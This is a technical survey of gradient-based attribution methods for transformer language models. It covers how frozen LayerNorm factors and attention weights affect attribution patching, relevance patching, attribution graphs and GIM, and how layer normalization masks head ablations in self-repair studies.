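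Both rules can be implemented with the `detach` function in the programming library PyTorch, which returns the same values but marks them as constants for gradient calculations. Detaching $\sigma$ and the attention weights leaves the model's output unchanged, and an ordinary gradient × input calculation then follows both rules. Detaching also made the calculation faster in Ali and colleagues' test, at 0.012 seconds per movie review instead of 0.017, because there are fewer gradients to compute.

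The rule is still in use, with small variations. *Playing the network backward* (2026) detaches the mean as well as the divisor, so the mean acts as a constant offset and can absorb some of the score. This probably matters little in most language models, where Gupta and colleagues found that centring removes almost nothing.

### How much each rule helped

Ali and colleagues tested the rules on nine classification tasks, covering seven text datasets, molecules and handwritten digits. For text, they replaced every token with an "unknown" marker, restored the tokens in order of score, highest first, and plotted the probability of the correct class. The area under the curve is larger if the method ranks the important tokens first.

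| Method | Movie reviews (SST-2) | Hateful tweets | Digits (MNIST) | Average of nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.640 | 0.324 | 0.535 |
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 0.772 | 0.942 | 0.728 |
| Attention weights frozen | 0.855 | 0.797 | 0.942 | 0.737 |
| LayerNorm factor frozen | 0.907 | 0.829 | 0.947 | 0.777 |
| Both frozen | 0.908 | 0.838 | 0.948 | 0.783 |

Freezing the LayerNorm factor alone achieved about 90% of the improvement from freezing both it and the attention weights. It also helped on all nine tasks in a second test, which removed the least relevant tokens first and measured how much the logits changed. Freezing only the attention weights made that test's results slightly worse on three tasks. On the digits, every gradient method did well, even though the sums of the gradient × input scores had been almost anticorrelated with the output. Scores can therefore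 rank inputs well even when their sum is not meaningful.

Both tests ran the original network, which recomputes its normalization factors whenever a token changes, yet scores from a network with frozen factors predicted the original's behaviour better. A likely reason is that replacing a token swaps one vector for another of similar length, so the factor changes little. Gradient × input instead extrapolates from the effect of shrinking the vector slightly towards zero, which changes its length.

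### Attribution patching

For an activation copied from the clean run into the corrupted run, attribution patching estimates the effect as

$$\hat{c} = (a_{cl} - a_{co}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\Big|_{a = a_{co}},$$

where $a_{cl}$ and $a_{co}$ are the activation's values in the two runs and $m$ is the output score, such as the logit difference. If the replacement activation is zero, this is gradient × input with the sign reversed.

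Nanda proposed the method in *Attribution Patching* because it is fast. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of patching every activation. He estimated a speedup of about 30,000 times for patching every head at every position in GPT-2 XL with a 100-token prompt.

Nanda compared the two methods on the name task in GPT-2 small. The estimates were good for the outputs of attention heads and for their queries, keys and values, but poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP. He had expected patches to the residual stream near the last layer to work almost perfectly, since little follows except the final normalization and a linear map to the logits.

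He attributes the failure largely to LayerNorm, whose derivative is zero for changes parallel to the residual stream. For changes at right angles to the stream, the derivative is the same as if LayerNorm divided by a constant. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a small component's output is usually close to a right angle to the stream, so LayerNorm hardly affects the estimate. But replacing the whole stream can produce a change with a large part parallel to the old stream, and the estimate ignores that part.

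For example, suppose the corrupted stream is $(3, 4)$, the output is again the first entry after RMSNorm, and a patch replaces the whole stream.

| Stream copied in | Actual change in output | Estimate from ordinary gradient | Estimate with frozen factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | +0.283 | +0.317 | +0.283 |
| (5, 0) | +0.566 | +0.905 | +0.566 |
| (6, 8) | 0 | 0 | +0.849 |

The streams $(4, 3)$ and $(5, 0)$ have the same length as the original, so freezing the factor gives the exact answer. The ordinary gradient overestimates the change by 12% for $(4, 3)$ and by 60% for $(5, 0)$, where the direction changes more. For $(6, 8)$, only the length changes, and normalization removes that change. The ordinary gradient correctly gives zero, while the frozen estimate is badly wrong.

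Nanda suggested freezing the normalization factors as a possible fix. He considered this principled if the model doesn't use LayerNorm for meaningful computation, and "pretty broken if it does". Baroni and colleagues later tested his explanation using versions of GPT-2 without layer normalization.

Attribution patching has other sources of error besides LayerNorm. Nanda thinks that the first MLP in GPT-2 small acts as an extension of the token embedding. Embeddings represent a discrete set of tokens, so a linear approximation may not work well between them. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) also found two kinds of failure that lead attribution patching to miss important components.

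### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) combines attribution patching with the LRP rules. Its method, relevance patching, keeps the formula above but replaces the gradient with the corresponding LRP coefficient. The method needs the same three passes through the model. It freezes the normalization factor but not the attention weights.

They also change how gradients pass through the MLPs. GPT-2's activation function, GELU, multiplies each number by a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the number itself. They treat this gate as a constant. The MLPs in Qwen2 and Gemma 2 multiply two values that both depend on the input, so for these models they also halve the coefficients to avoid counting the input twice.

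The study compared estimates from attribution patching and relevance patching with the actual effects of activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts from the name task. The table gives the correlation for attribution patching first, then for relevance patching.

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
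| GPT-2 large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 → 0.948 | 0.879 → 0.903 | 0.695 → 0.874 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |

Relevance patching did better than attribution patching for the residual stream and MLP outputs in all eight models tested. For attention outputs, it did better in seven and slightly worse in GPT-2 small, where attribution patching was already very accurate. The attention result fits Nanda's observation that ordinary gradients work well for small activations. The near-zero correlation in GPT-2 large (0.006) may come from a few very poor estimates, since a few extreme values can dominate this kind of correlation.

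Rezaei Jafari and colleagues froze the LayerNorm factor and changed the activation functions at the same time, without testing the rules separately, so the improvement can't be credited to freezing alone. Edin and colleagues tested two rules, freezing the LayerNorm factor and dividing the gradients of products by the number of inputs, and found considerably larger gains from using both than from using either one separately. How much freezing helps therefore seems to depend on how the method handles the rest of the network.

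Relevance patching can also replace slower methods. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used it to find circuits in Pythia-70M that make verbs agree with their subjects. These circuits preserved the model's performance about as well as circuits found with Integrated Gradients, which needed ten steps for each estimate.

### Attribution graphs

Freezing both normalizers also makes it possible to diagram a model's computation on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) developed such diagrams, called attribution graphs, in *Circuit Tracing*. They studied an 18-layer research model and the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

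They began by training a transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLPs using a very large number of "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many of them respond to a recognizable concept. For a given prompt, they then built a substitute for the original model in four steps:

1. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder's features.
2. Add the transcoder's errors back as constants.
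3. Freeze the attention weights.
4. Freeze the normalization factors.

On that prompt, the substitute produces exactly the same output as the original model. The only nonlinear steps left are the activation functions of the features themselves, so the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the sum over all paths to the target feature through residual connections and frozen attention heads. The product $a_s w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the graph's edge from source to target. The weights of the edges into a feature sum to the input to its activation function, so conservation holds at every feature.

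The model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph for this prompt has three main paths, which run from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features that promote each word's first letter, to the answer.

| Method | Normalization factor | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | Recomputed | Recomputed |
| Relevance patching | Frozen | Recomputed |
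| CP-LRP | Frozen | Frozen |
| Attribution graphs | Frozen | Frozen |

Other researchers have adopted the approach since Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released the software for models with public weights. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) built graphs for Gemma 3 4B, which processes images as well as text. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) used the same kind of graph to study linear probes. Both papers froze the attention weights and the normalization factors.

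### What a graph with frozen normalizers leaves out

An attribution graph can show what information an attention head moved, but not why the head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally" because a head attends to what followed the earlier "Aunt", but the graph only shows that "Sally" appeared earlier and that this raised the logit for "Sally". In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt, without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where this limitation made the graphs "essentially useless". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addressed the problem by explaining attention patterns in terms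 of pairs of features and adding this information to the graphs.

The frozen normalization factor creates a similar gap. Ameisen and colleagues note that the residual stream grows exponentially with depth in many models, and they mention Heimersheim and Turner's conjecture that later layers write longer vectors partly to reduce the influence of old information, since normalization divides a longer stream by a larger number. An attribution graph would show this only as weaker edges from early features, with no edges connecting those features to the components that lengthened the stream.

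The graph also has gaps unrelated to normalization. It treats the transcoder's errors as unexplained inputs, and by default it omits inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. In one prompt that disguised a malware request with odd spelling and capitals, nearly everything at the disguised words was transcoder error, so the graph could not show why the model refused.

### Testing the graphs on the original model

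Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs by changing features in the original model and comparing the results with the graphs' predictions. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in the graph one at a time and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72.

This is good evidence that the graphs identify important connections, but it has two weaknesses. The intervention experiments held the attention weights at their original values, so they could not reveal errors caused by freezing them. With attention fixed, an experiment is also almost certain to confirm a direct edge, because both measure the same linear effect. Ameisen and colleagues point out that only indirect effects are a real test, such as whether suppressing feature A, which reduces feature B, in turn reduces feature C.

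When the same changes were made in the original model and in its frozen substitute, the activations of the two models shifted in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The shifts diverged further over the following layers, far more in size than in direction.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the missing normalization is the reason. In the original model, a change that lengthens the residual stream also raises the divisor, which limits the change's effect on later layers. The substitute model keeps the divisor fixed, so it lacks this limit, and errors in magnitude can build up from layer to layer. They did not test this explanation by restoring the normalization. Both models used the same frozen attention weights, so attention patterns cannot explain the difference. The remaining candidates are the normalization factors and the transcoder's imperfect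 approximation of the MLPs. An attribution graph therefore shows whether one feature raises or lowers another more reliably than it shows by how much, especially when the two are many layers apart.

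## Gradient attribution through the softmax inside attention

Gradient methods that freeze the LayerNorm factor differ in how they treat the attention weights. Some freeze these weights too, which gives the queries and keys no credit. Others let the gradient pass through the softmax, where it can vanish for tokens the head relies on. Edin and colleagues traced part of this problem to tokens that carry the same information, and proposed a remedy. Whether a remedy looks successful depends a good deal on whether the test removes things one at a time or many at once.

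### The gradient of an attention score

For one head at one position, $a_j$ is the attention score for token $j$, $s_j$ is the attention weight after the softmax, and $z$ is the logit to be explained. The gradient $g_j = \partial z/\partial s_j$ measures how much a small increase in the weight on token $j$ would raise the logit. As in the analysis of BERT's separator, $g_j$ is the dot product of the token's transformed value vector with the gradient at the head's output.

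Raising the score $a_j$ raises $s_j$ and lowers every other weight, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j(1-s_j)\,g_j - \sum_{k\neq j}s_j s_k\,g_k = s_j\sum_{k\neq j}s_k\,(g_j-g_k).$$

The last step holds because the weights sum to one. The result has the same contrastive form as the gradient of a class probability. It also equals $s_j(g_j - \bar g)$, where $\bar g = \sum_k s_k g_k$ is the attention-weighted average over the tokens. A score therefore gets nonzero attribution only if its token's contribution differs from that average.

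The gradient can vanish for two reasons. One is saturation, when one token has nearly all the weight and so makes up nearly all of the average. Suppose a head attends to two tokens with scores 6 and 0 and values 1 and 0, so its output equals the first token's weight, 0.998. If a patch lowers the first score to 0, the output falls to 0.5. But the gradient before the patch is only 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a drop of 0.015 instead of 0.498.

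Kramár and colleagues corrected this in 2024 with AtP\*. When a patch changes a query or key, AtP\* recomputes the head's softmax exactly and multiplies the change in each attention weight by $g_j$. In the example, this gives the true drop. AtP\* still uses a gradient to approximate the rest of the network, so it takes much less compute than patching each component.

### Two tokens with the same information

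The other reason is redundancy. If all the tokens with substantial weight have the same $g$, every difference $g_j - g_k$ that matters is zero. Edin and colleagues illustrate this with a head whose weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on tokens with values 1, 1 and 0. (A softmax weight is never exactly zero, so the third weight is really just very small.)

| Scores removed | Attention weights | Head's output |
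|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 |
| First | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Second | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| First and second | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

Removing either score alone doesn't change the output, because the softmax moves its weight to the other token, which has the same value. Removing both changes the output completely. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and compare it to a firing squad, an example from Judea Pearl's work on causality. If two soldiers shoot a prisoner, stopping only one doesn't save him, but it would be odd to conclude that neither was responsible.

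Gradient attribution gives different results before and after the softmax. After the softmax, the gradients with respect to the first two weights are both 1, so gradient × input gives each weight a credit of 0.5. Before the softmax, the gradients with respect to the two scores are zero. AtP\* doesn't help here, since recomputing the softmax after removing one score correctly shows that the output stays at 1.

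Edin and colleagues describe their remedy as approximating the gradient under a simultaneous change to several scores. But a tiny simultaneous change wouldn't help either, because a gradient's estimate for a joint change is the sum of its estimates for the separate changes, and here that sum is close to zero. The effect appears only when both scores fall far enough for the third token to receive substantial weight.

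### How often it happens

To find cases of self-repair in real models, Edin and colleagues examined the rows containing the top 1% of attention weights, ranked by $g_j s_j$. They counted a row as self-repair if at least two tokens had weights above 0.01 and the values of $g$ for those tokens were nearly equal, with a standard deviation below a tenth of the mean. Every input contained such cases, and the average number per input ranged from 65 to 1,200, depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on the thresholds, which they chose only to get a set of examples.

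They then removed the two largest scores in each case, first separately and then together. The joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects. The formula predicts this for rows with nearly equal $g$, so the result confirms that the mechanism works in real models. However, it doesn't show how much self-repair distorts attribution overall.

### A higher temperature in the backward pass

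The remedy, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), leaves the model's output unchanged and alters only how gradients flow backwards. It makes three changes:

1. It recomputes each attention softmax with its scores divided by a temperature of 2, and uses the resulting flatter weights for the softmax gradient.
2. It freezes the LayerNorm factor.
3. It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input: queries and keys, attention weights and values, and the two branches of a gated MLP.

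The third change corrects the double counting that gradient × input produces at such products. Edin and colleagues admit that halving is crude because a component may affect the query much more than the key.

The higher temperature increases the gradients by giving low-weight tokens more weight. Suppose the scores in the redundancy example are 6, 6 and 0. The third token's weight is 0.0012, and the gradient for each of the first two scores is 0.0006. Halving the scores raises the third token's weight to 0.024 and the two gradients to 0.006, which is about ten times as large but still far below the gradient of 1 for the first two tokens' weights. If every token in the row had the same $g$, the gradients for the scores would be zero at any temperature.

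In plots for several models and datasets, gradients computed with a higher softmax temperature matched the effect of removing both scores together better than ordinary gradients did. But Edin and colleagues developed this step by trying techniques and keeping those that best approximated that effect, so the better match is partly a result of how they chose them.

The remedy also assumes that a change affects all the redundant scores. That is reasonable for an upstream component that helps a head find both tokens, but wrong for a component that affects only one of them. Edin and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the right estimate depends on the causal question. It is difficult to work out which scores a change will reach in a deep network, because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth.

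### Scores on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller et al., 2025) compares methods for finding circuits. It includes the name task, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice questions, with models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Each method ranks all the connections between a model's components. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked share, replaces the rest with activations from a different prompt, and measures how much of the model's logit difference remains. It repeats this for circuits containing 0.1% to 100% of the connections.

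The benchmark summarizes the resulting curve with two metrics. CPR is the area under the curve, so higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, the full model's level, so lower is better.

| Method | Average CPR | Average CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching with Integrated Gradients | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

A random ranking has a CPR of 0.27. GIM beat the Integrated Gradients version on CPR in all 11 combinations of model and task, and it used one backward pass instead of several. The two tied on CMD.

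A CPR of 2.13 means that the circuits averaged more than twice the full model's logit difference, because they left out harmful components such as negative heads. A method therefore scores higher on CPR if it ranks those components last. CMD uses the absolute values of the scores, so their signs don't matter. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's advantage comes from better separating helpful components from harmful ones. They also object that CMD penalizes a method for correctly giving a harmful component a high score. The objection is fair, but CPR has the opposite bias, since a circuit with twice the model's logit difference scores well even though it is not a close copy of the model.

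### Which of the three changes matters

Edin and colleagues tested the three changes separately on a task that takes less compute, ranking the tokens of a prompt. They replaced tokens with a blank in order of score and measured the average drop in the output as a share of its original value. A good ranking should produce a large drop when the highest-scoring tokens are replaced first and a small drop when the lowest-scoring tokens are replaced first. The table shows their results averaged over five models and six datasets.

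| Version | Drop, highest scores first | Drop, lowest scores first |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the higher temperature | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without the frozen LayerNorm factor | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without the halved gradients | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The higher temperature, the only change aimed at attention self-repair, contributes very little. Self-repair may be common but have little effect on how tokens are ranked, since a redundant token still gets credit through its value vector. Edin and colleagues expect the results to carry over to circuits because the gradient calculations are the same, but they didn't repeat the test on circuits.

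Freezing the LayerNorm factor didn't help equally in every model. In Qwen2.5 3B, removing the highest-scoring tokens caused at least as large a drop without freezing as with it on all six datasets.

### Whether to propagate through the attention weights

GIM sends gradients through the attention softmax, whereas CP-LRP, the conservative rules of Ali and colleagues, treats the attention weights as constants. Achtibat and colleagues argued in 2024 that holding the weights constant makes explanations unfaithful, and proposed AttnLRP. Where attention weights multiply values, AttnLRP gives half the relevance to each. It passes the weights' half back through the softmax, then splits it equally between queries and keys.

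Its rule for the softmax is

$$R(a_j) = a_j\Big(R(s_j) - s_j\sum_k R(s_k)\Big).$$

If the relevance of each weight is $s_j g_j$, this becomes $a_j s_j(g_j-\bar g)$, which is the attention score times its ordinary gradient. AttnLRP's attributions therefore vanish under saturation and redundancy, just as ordinary gradients do. They also depend on the absolute size of $a_j$, although adding the same constant to every attention score in a row doesn't affect the model.

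*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) compared the two methods on BERT models trained to classify film reviews, using single sentences from SST and full reviews from IMDB. The leave-one-out test hides one token at a time, records the change in the logit, and measures how well each method's scores correlate with these changes. The deletion test removes tokens cumulatively, once from most to least relevant and once in the reverse order, and measures the gap between the two curves.

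| Scores from | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: deletion gap | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did on SST, and about as well on IMDB. You et al. say that CP-LRP does worse than AttnLRP on deletion tests, but their results show this only on SST, where the gap is just 0.04. Even on SST, CP-LRP did better when the least relevant tokens were deleted first.

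They suggest that propagating through the softmax causes two errors:

- **Structural bias.** When all the scores in a row are equal, the softmax still produces nonzero, equal weights. LRP spreads relevance over these tokens, even if they contain nothing and removing them would have almost no effect.
- **Linearization error.** When the scores are large but similar, the weights are also flat, and the derivative at that point says little about what would happen if a token disappeared entirely.

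These errors may not account for the whole difference on SST, because CP-LRP also avoids splitting relevance between weights and values. You et al. show that the equal split gives different relevances depending on the order of multiplication, even though the function is the same. For $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$, multiplying the first two numbers first gives relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying the last two first gives 12, 6 and 6, although setting any one of the numbers to zero lowers the result by 24. You et al. also trained a small digit classifier with attention but no softmax, and computed the same product in two orders. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79.

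On SST, a mixture of the two methods did better than either one alone. It froze the attention weights in layers 3 to 12 and propagated through them in the first two layers, which gave a correlation of 0.53 with leave-one-out and a deletion gap of 0.95. On IMDB, it did about as well as CP-LRP. Whether it is better to freeze the weights or propagate through them may therefore depend on the layer.

### One removal or many

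The last row of the table shows why the choice of test matters. Leave-one-out scores are exact by definition, yet they did worse than both LRP methods on the deletion test, with less than half the gap on IMDB. Part of this may be because the IMDB test removed blocks of 16 tokens, but redundancy would have the same effect. If a review says twice that a film is dull, hiding either mention may change little, so leave-one-out ranks both low, even though a deletion test eventually removes both.

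In the two-token head, for example, leave-one-out gives both tokens zero, while CP-LRP divides all the credit between them. Someone who wants to know what would happen without one particular word should prefer leave-one-out, and CP-LRP approximated it better on SST. Someone who wants to know which words the prediction is based on should give more weight to the deletion test.

For circuits, too, an approximation such as GIM can outperform exact activation patching, because the benchmark removes many connections together while exact patching removes them one at a time. On the name task in GPT-2 small, exact patching had a CPR of 2.30, slightly above GIM's 2.24. In Qwen2.5 0.5B, however, it had 1.21 against GIM's 2.02 on the same task, and 0.85 against 2.47 on multiple-choice questions.

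### A comparison of the backward rules

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) tested the competing rules on the same benchmark, but ranked whole attention heads and MLPs instead of connections. All four methods below freeze the LayerNorm factor. The first, a version of relevance patching, also freezes the attention weights.

| Treatment of attention | Average CPR |
|---|---|
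| Weights frozen | 0.72 |
| Ordinary gradients through queries and keys | 0.85 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 |
| GIM | 1.31 |

Propagating through the softmax alone raises the score slightly, from 0.72 to 0.85. AttnLRP raises it further, to 1.32, and because it leaves the softmax gradient unmodified, this larger gain comes from halving the gradients at the two products inside attention. GIM's higher temperature adds no visible gain, although GIM also treats the MLPs' activation functions differently, which could hide a small one. Halving also mattered most in Edin and colleagues' own test. They also compared the two methods directly on tokens, over 30 combinations of Llama and Qwen models with datasets, and both averaged a drop of 0.69 when the highest-scoring tokens were removed first.

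Other ways of handling the softmax did no better. Arora and colleagues tried a rule that conserves relevance across the softmax, which lowered the average to 0.56, below the result for frozen weights. AtP\* differed from plain attribution patching by at most 0.03 in the eight model-task combinations with scores for both. Integrated Gradients with ten steps reached 1.30 without any special rules, but it needed ten times as many backward passes.

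Arora and colleagues' own method learns a ranking of components by gradient descent instead of estimating each component's effect separately. Each training step picks a random number of components to keep, partly replaces the others' activations with those from a second prompt, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the original answer. Because many components change together during training, redundancy between them affects the ranking directly. The method averaged 2.06 after 500 steps. On the benchmark's test set, it beat AttnLRP by 0.74, GIM by 0.75, and exact patching of one component at a time by 0.92.

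These gaps are large, but CPR again gives higher scores to rankings that put harmful components last. Arora and colleagues therefore also measured how well small circuits preserve the right answer. Their method scored 0.48, Integrated Gradients 0.47, AttnLRP 0.43 and GIM 0.42.

### Explaining a single attention weight

All of these methods explain a logit. A researcher may instead want to know why a head attends to a particular token, which attribution graphs with frozen attention don't explain. Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the query's position and one at the key's. The split is exact because the score is a dot product. But it applies to the score before the softmax, so it would credit a feature that raises every token's score equally, even though that feature doesn't change where the head attends.

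Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, measured contributions after the softmax. They split the input to a head into "signals", each of which is one earlier component's output along one direction that the head's query-key matrix reads. They used Integrated Gradients to estimate how much each signal contributes to the attention weight, including through its effect on competing tokens. They then removed the signals in order of importance, recomputing the softmax each time, until the weight fell below a threshold. The removed signals are the explanation for the weight, and repeating the procedure on earlier heads gives a circuit.

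The previous method used a linear stand-in for the softmax. With the new method, the average circuit for the name task shrank from 7,086 connections to 215 in Gemma 2 2B and from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small, while still accounting for the same attention decisions. The new method also defines the signals more narrowly, so the whole reduction can't be attributed to the change in how it handles the softmax.

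Redundant tokens are less of a problem here because the attribution target is the weight on one token. In the two-token head, removing the first score lowers the first weight from 0.5 to 0 even though the output stays the same. The explanation is correct for the head's attention, but it doesn't show whether that attention affected the answer.

The circuits did reveal differences that a list of important heads would miss. In GPT-2 small, name mover head 9.9 attends to the right name whichever order the two names come in, but it uses different signals for each order. When the right name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 responds to that mark. When the right name comes first, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions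 from examples of text that activated each signal. In a statistical test against random text, 63% of the descriptions passed for GPT-2 small, but only 31% did for Gemma 2 2B.

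## Ablating an attention head while layer normalization rescales the rest

To ablate an attention head, a researcher replaces its output and reruns the rest of the model, whereas gradient methods estimate the effect of such a change. In the rerun, layer normalization computes a new divisor, which rescales everything else in the residual stream. This rescaling can mask part of the head's contribution and can even make removing a helpful head look like an improvement.

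### Direct effect and direct logit attribution

An attention head affects a logit directly, through the vector it adds to the final residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later components compute. The direct effect leaves out the indirect part. For a final stream $r$ and a component's output $c$, Baroni and colleagues define it as the logits with the component minus the logits without it:

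$$\text{DE}(c) = \text{LN}(r)\,W_U - \text{LN}(r-c)\,W_U.$$

The second LayerNorm computes a new divisor for the shortened sum $r-c$. Direct logit attribution (DLA) keeps the divisor from the actual run:

$$\text{DLA}(c) = \text{LN}_{\text{frozen}}(c)\,W_U.$$

For a single token, let $w$ be its unembedding column with the centring and learned scale folded in, and let $S$ and $S'$ be the normalization factors of $r$ and $r-c$. Constant offsets cancel in the direct effect, which leaves

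$$\text{DE}(c) = \frac{w\cdot r}{S} - \frac{w\cdot(r-c)}{S'}, \qquad \text{DLA}(c) = \frac{w\cdot c}{S}.$$

A component's direct logit attribution (DLA) score matches its exact direct effect if removing the component leaves layer normalization's scaling factor unchanged. In GPT-2 small, the two differ by about half the size of the average direct effect. Unlike DLA scores, exact direct effects generally don't add up to the logit.

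The two self-repair studies below use "direct effect" for the version with the frozen factor, called DLA here.

### The Hydra effect

Self-repair means that the rest of a network makes up for an ablated component. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They measured each layer's importance to the model's top answer on 1,209 prompts that require a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They calculated the layer's direct logit attribution (DLA), and they also recorded how much the answer's logit changed when they replaced the layer's output with its output from other prompts.

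McGrath and colleagues expected ablating a layer to lower the answer's logit by at least the layer's direct logit attribution (DLA), because ablation also removes information that later layers use. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Late MLPs also offset some of the loss. They normally lower the logit of the top answer, and they lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the answer was ablated.

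In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Kevin Wang and colleagues had suggested that such backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't explain them here.

McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in later attention layers and MLPs. Their sum has no separate term for the final normalization factor.

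### Self-repair of single heads

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for the same behaviour in single heads and on ordinary text. They tested models including several sizes of Pythia, GPT-2 small and medium, and Llama-7B. They generally used a million tokens from the Pile, Pythia's training dataset, for Pythia and GPT-2, and fewer for the other models. They mainly used resample ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on unrelated text. For a smaller set of heads, they also tried replacing the output with its average (mean ablation) or with zeros (zero ablation).

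They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct logit attribution (DLA). If a head contributes 0.5 directly to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Each head matters for few tokens, so they averaged over the 2% of tokens where its DLA was highest.

Self-repair partly offset the ablation of many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, the repair exceeded the head's whole contribution, so the logit rose. For some heads, the size of the contribution had no clear relation to the effect of ablation.

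Pythia-1B showed self-repair even for heads in its last layer. In Pythia, each layer's attention heads and MLP run in parallel, so only the final normalization and the unembedding act on the output of a last-layer head.

### How a smaller divisor makes up for a missing head

Suppose an ablation changes the output of a last-layer head by $\Delta H$, and the normalization factor changes from $S$ to $S'$. Leaving out the constant offset, the logit was $w\cdot r/S$ before the ablation. Afterwards it is

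$$\frac{w\cdot(r+\Delta H)}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\frac{w\cdot r}{S}+\frac{w\cdot\Delta H}{S}\right) = \frac{S}{S'}\big(\text{logit}+\Delta\text{DLA}\big).$$

Subtracting the original logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DLA}.$$

If ablating the head shortens the residual stream vector, $S/S'$ is above 1 and layer normalization amplifies everything that remains. The whole logit is usually much larger than one head's share of it, so a small change in this factor can offset much of the drop from removing the head.

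The table shows the result of completely removing a head that contributes 0.3 to a token's logit of 10, so that $\Delta\text{DLA} = -0.3$.

| $S/S'$ | Amplification of the existing logit | Loss of the head's contribution | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | −0.300 | −0.300 |
| 1.01 | +0.100 | −0.303 | −0.203 |
| 1.02 | +0.200 | −0.306 | −0.106 |
| 1.04 | +0.400 | −0.312 | +0.088 |

In the last row, removing a head with a DLA of +0.3 raises the logit by about 0.09, so the head's exact direct effect is about −0.09. At this ratio, the sign flips for any head that contributes less than 3.8% of the logit.

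Logits have no absolute zero point, so the size of the first term depends on the choice of zero. Rushing and Nanda set the zero by subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary.

Rescaling can also raise the right token's logit without making that token more likely, because it multiplies all the logits by the same number, apart from the offset. If a wrong token has a logit of 12 in the example, amplification adds 0.48 to it and only 0.40 to the right token, so the gap between them grows by 0.08. The amplification itself leaves the ranking of tokens unchanged and raises the probability of the top token. This is another reason to report a logit difference, which the same formula describes if "logit" and "DLA" both refer to the difference.

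### When the factor shrinks

Writing $q = r-c$ for everything except the head, the squared length of the centred stream falls under zero ablation by

$$\lVert q+c\rVert^2-\lVert q\rVert^2 = \lVert c\rVert^2 + 2\,q\cdot c.$$

The stream therefore gets shorter unless the head's output points strongly against the rest. Resample ablation replaces that output with a new vector of perhaps similar length, so the first term mostly cancels. The change in the stream's length then depends mainly on whether the original output was better aligned with the stream than its replacement. Rushing and Nanda expect the original to be better aligned when the head strongly promotes the right token, since other components are probably promoting that token too.

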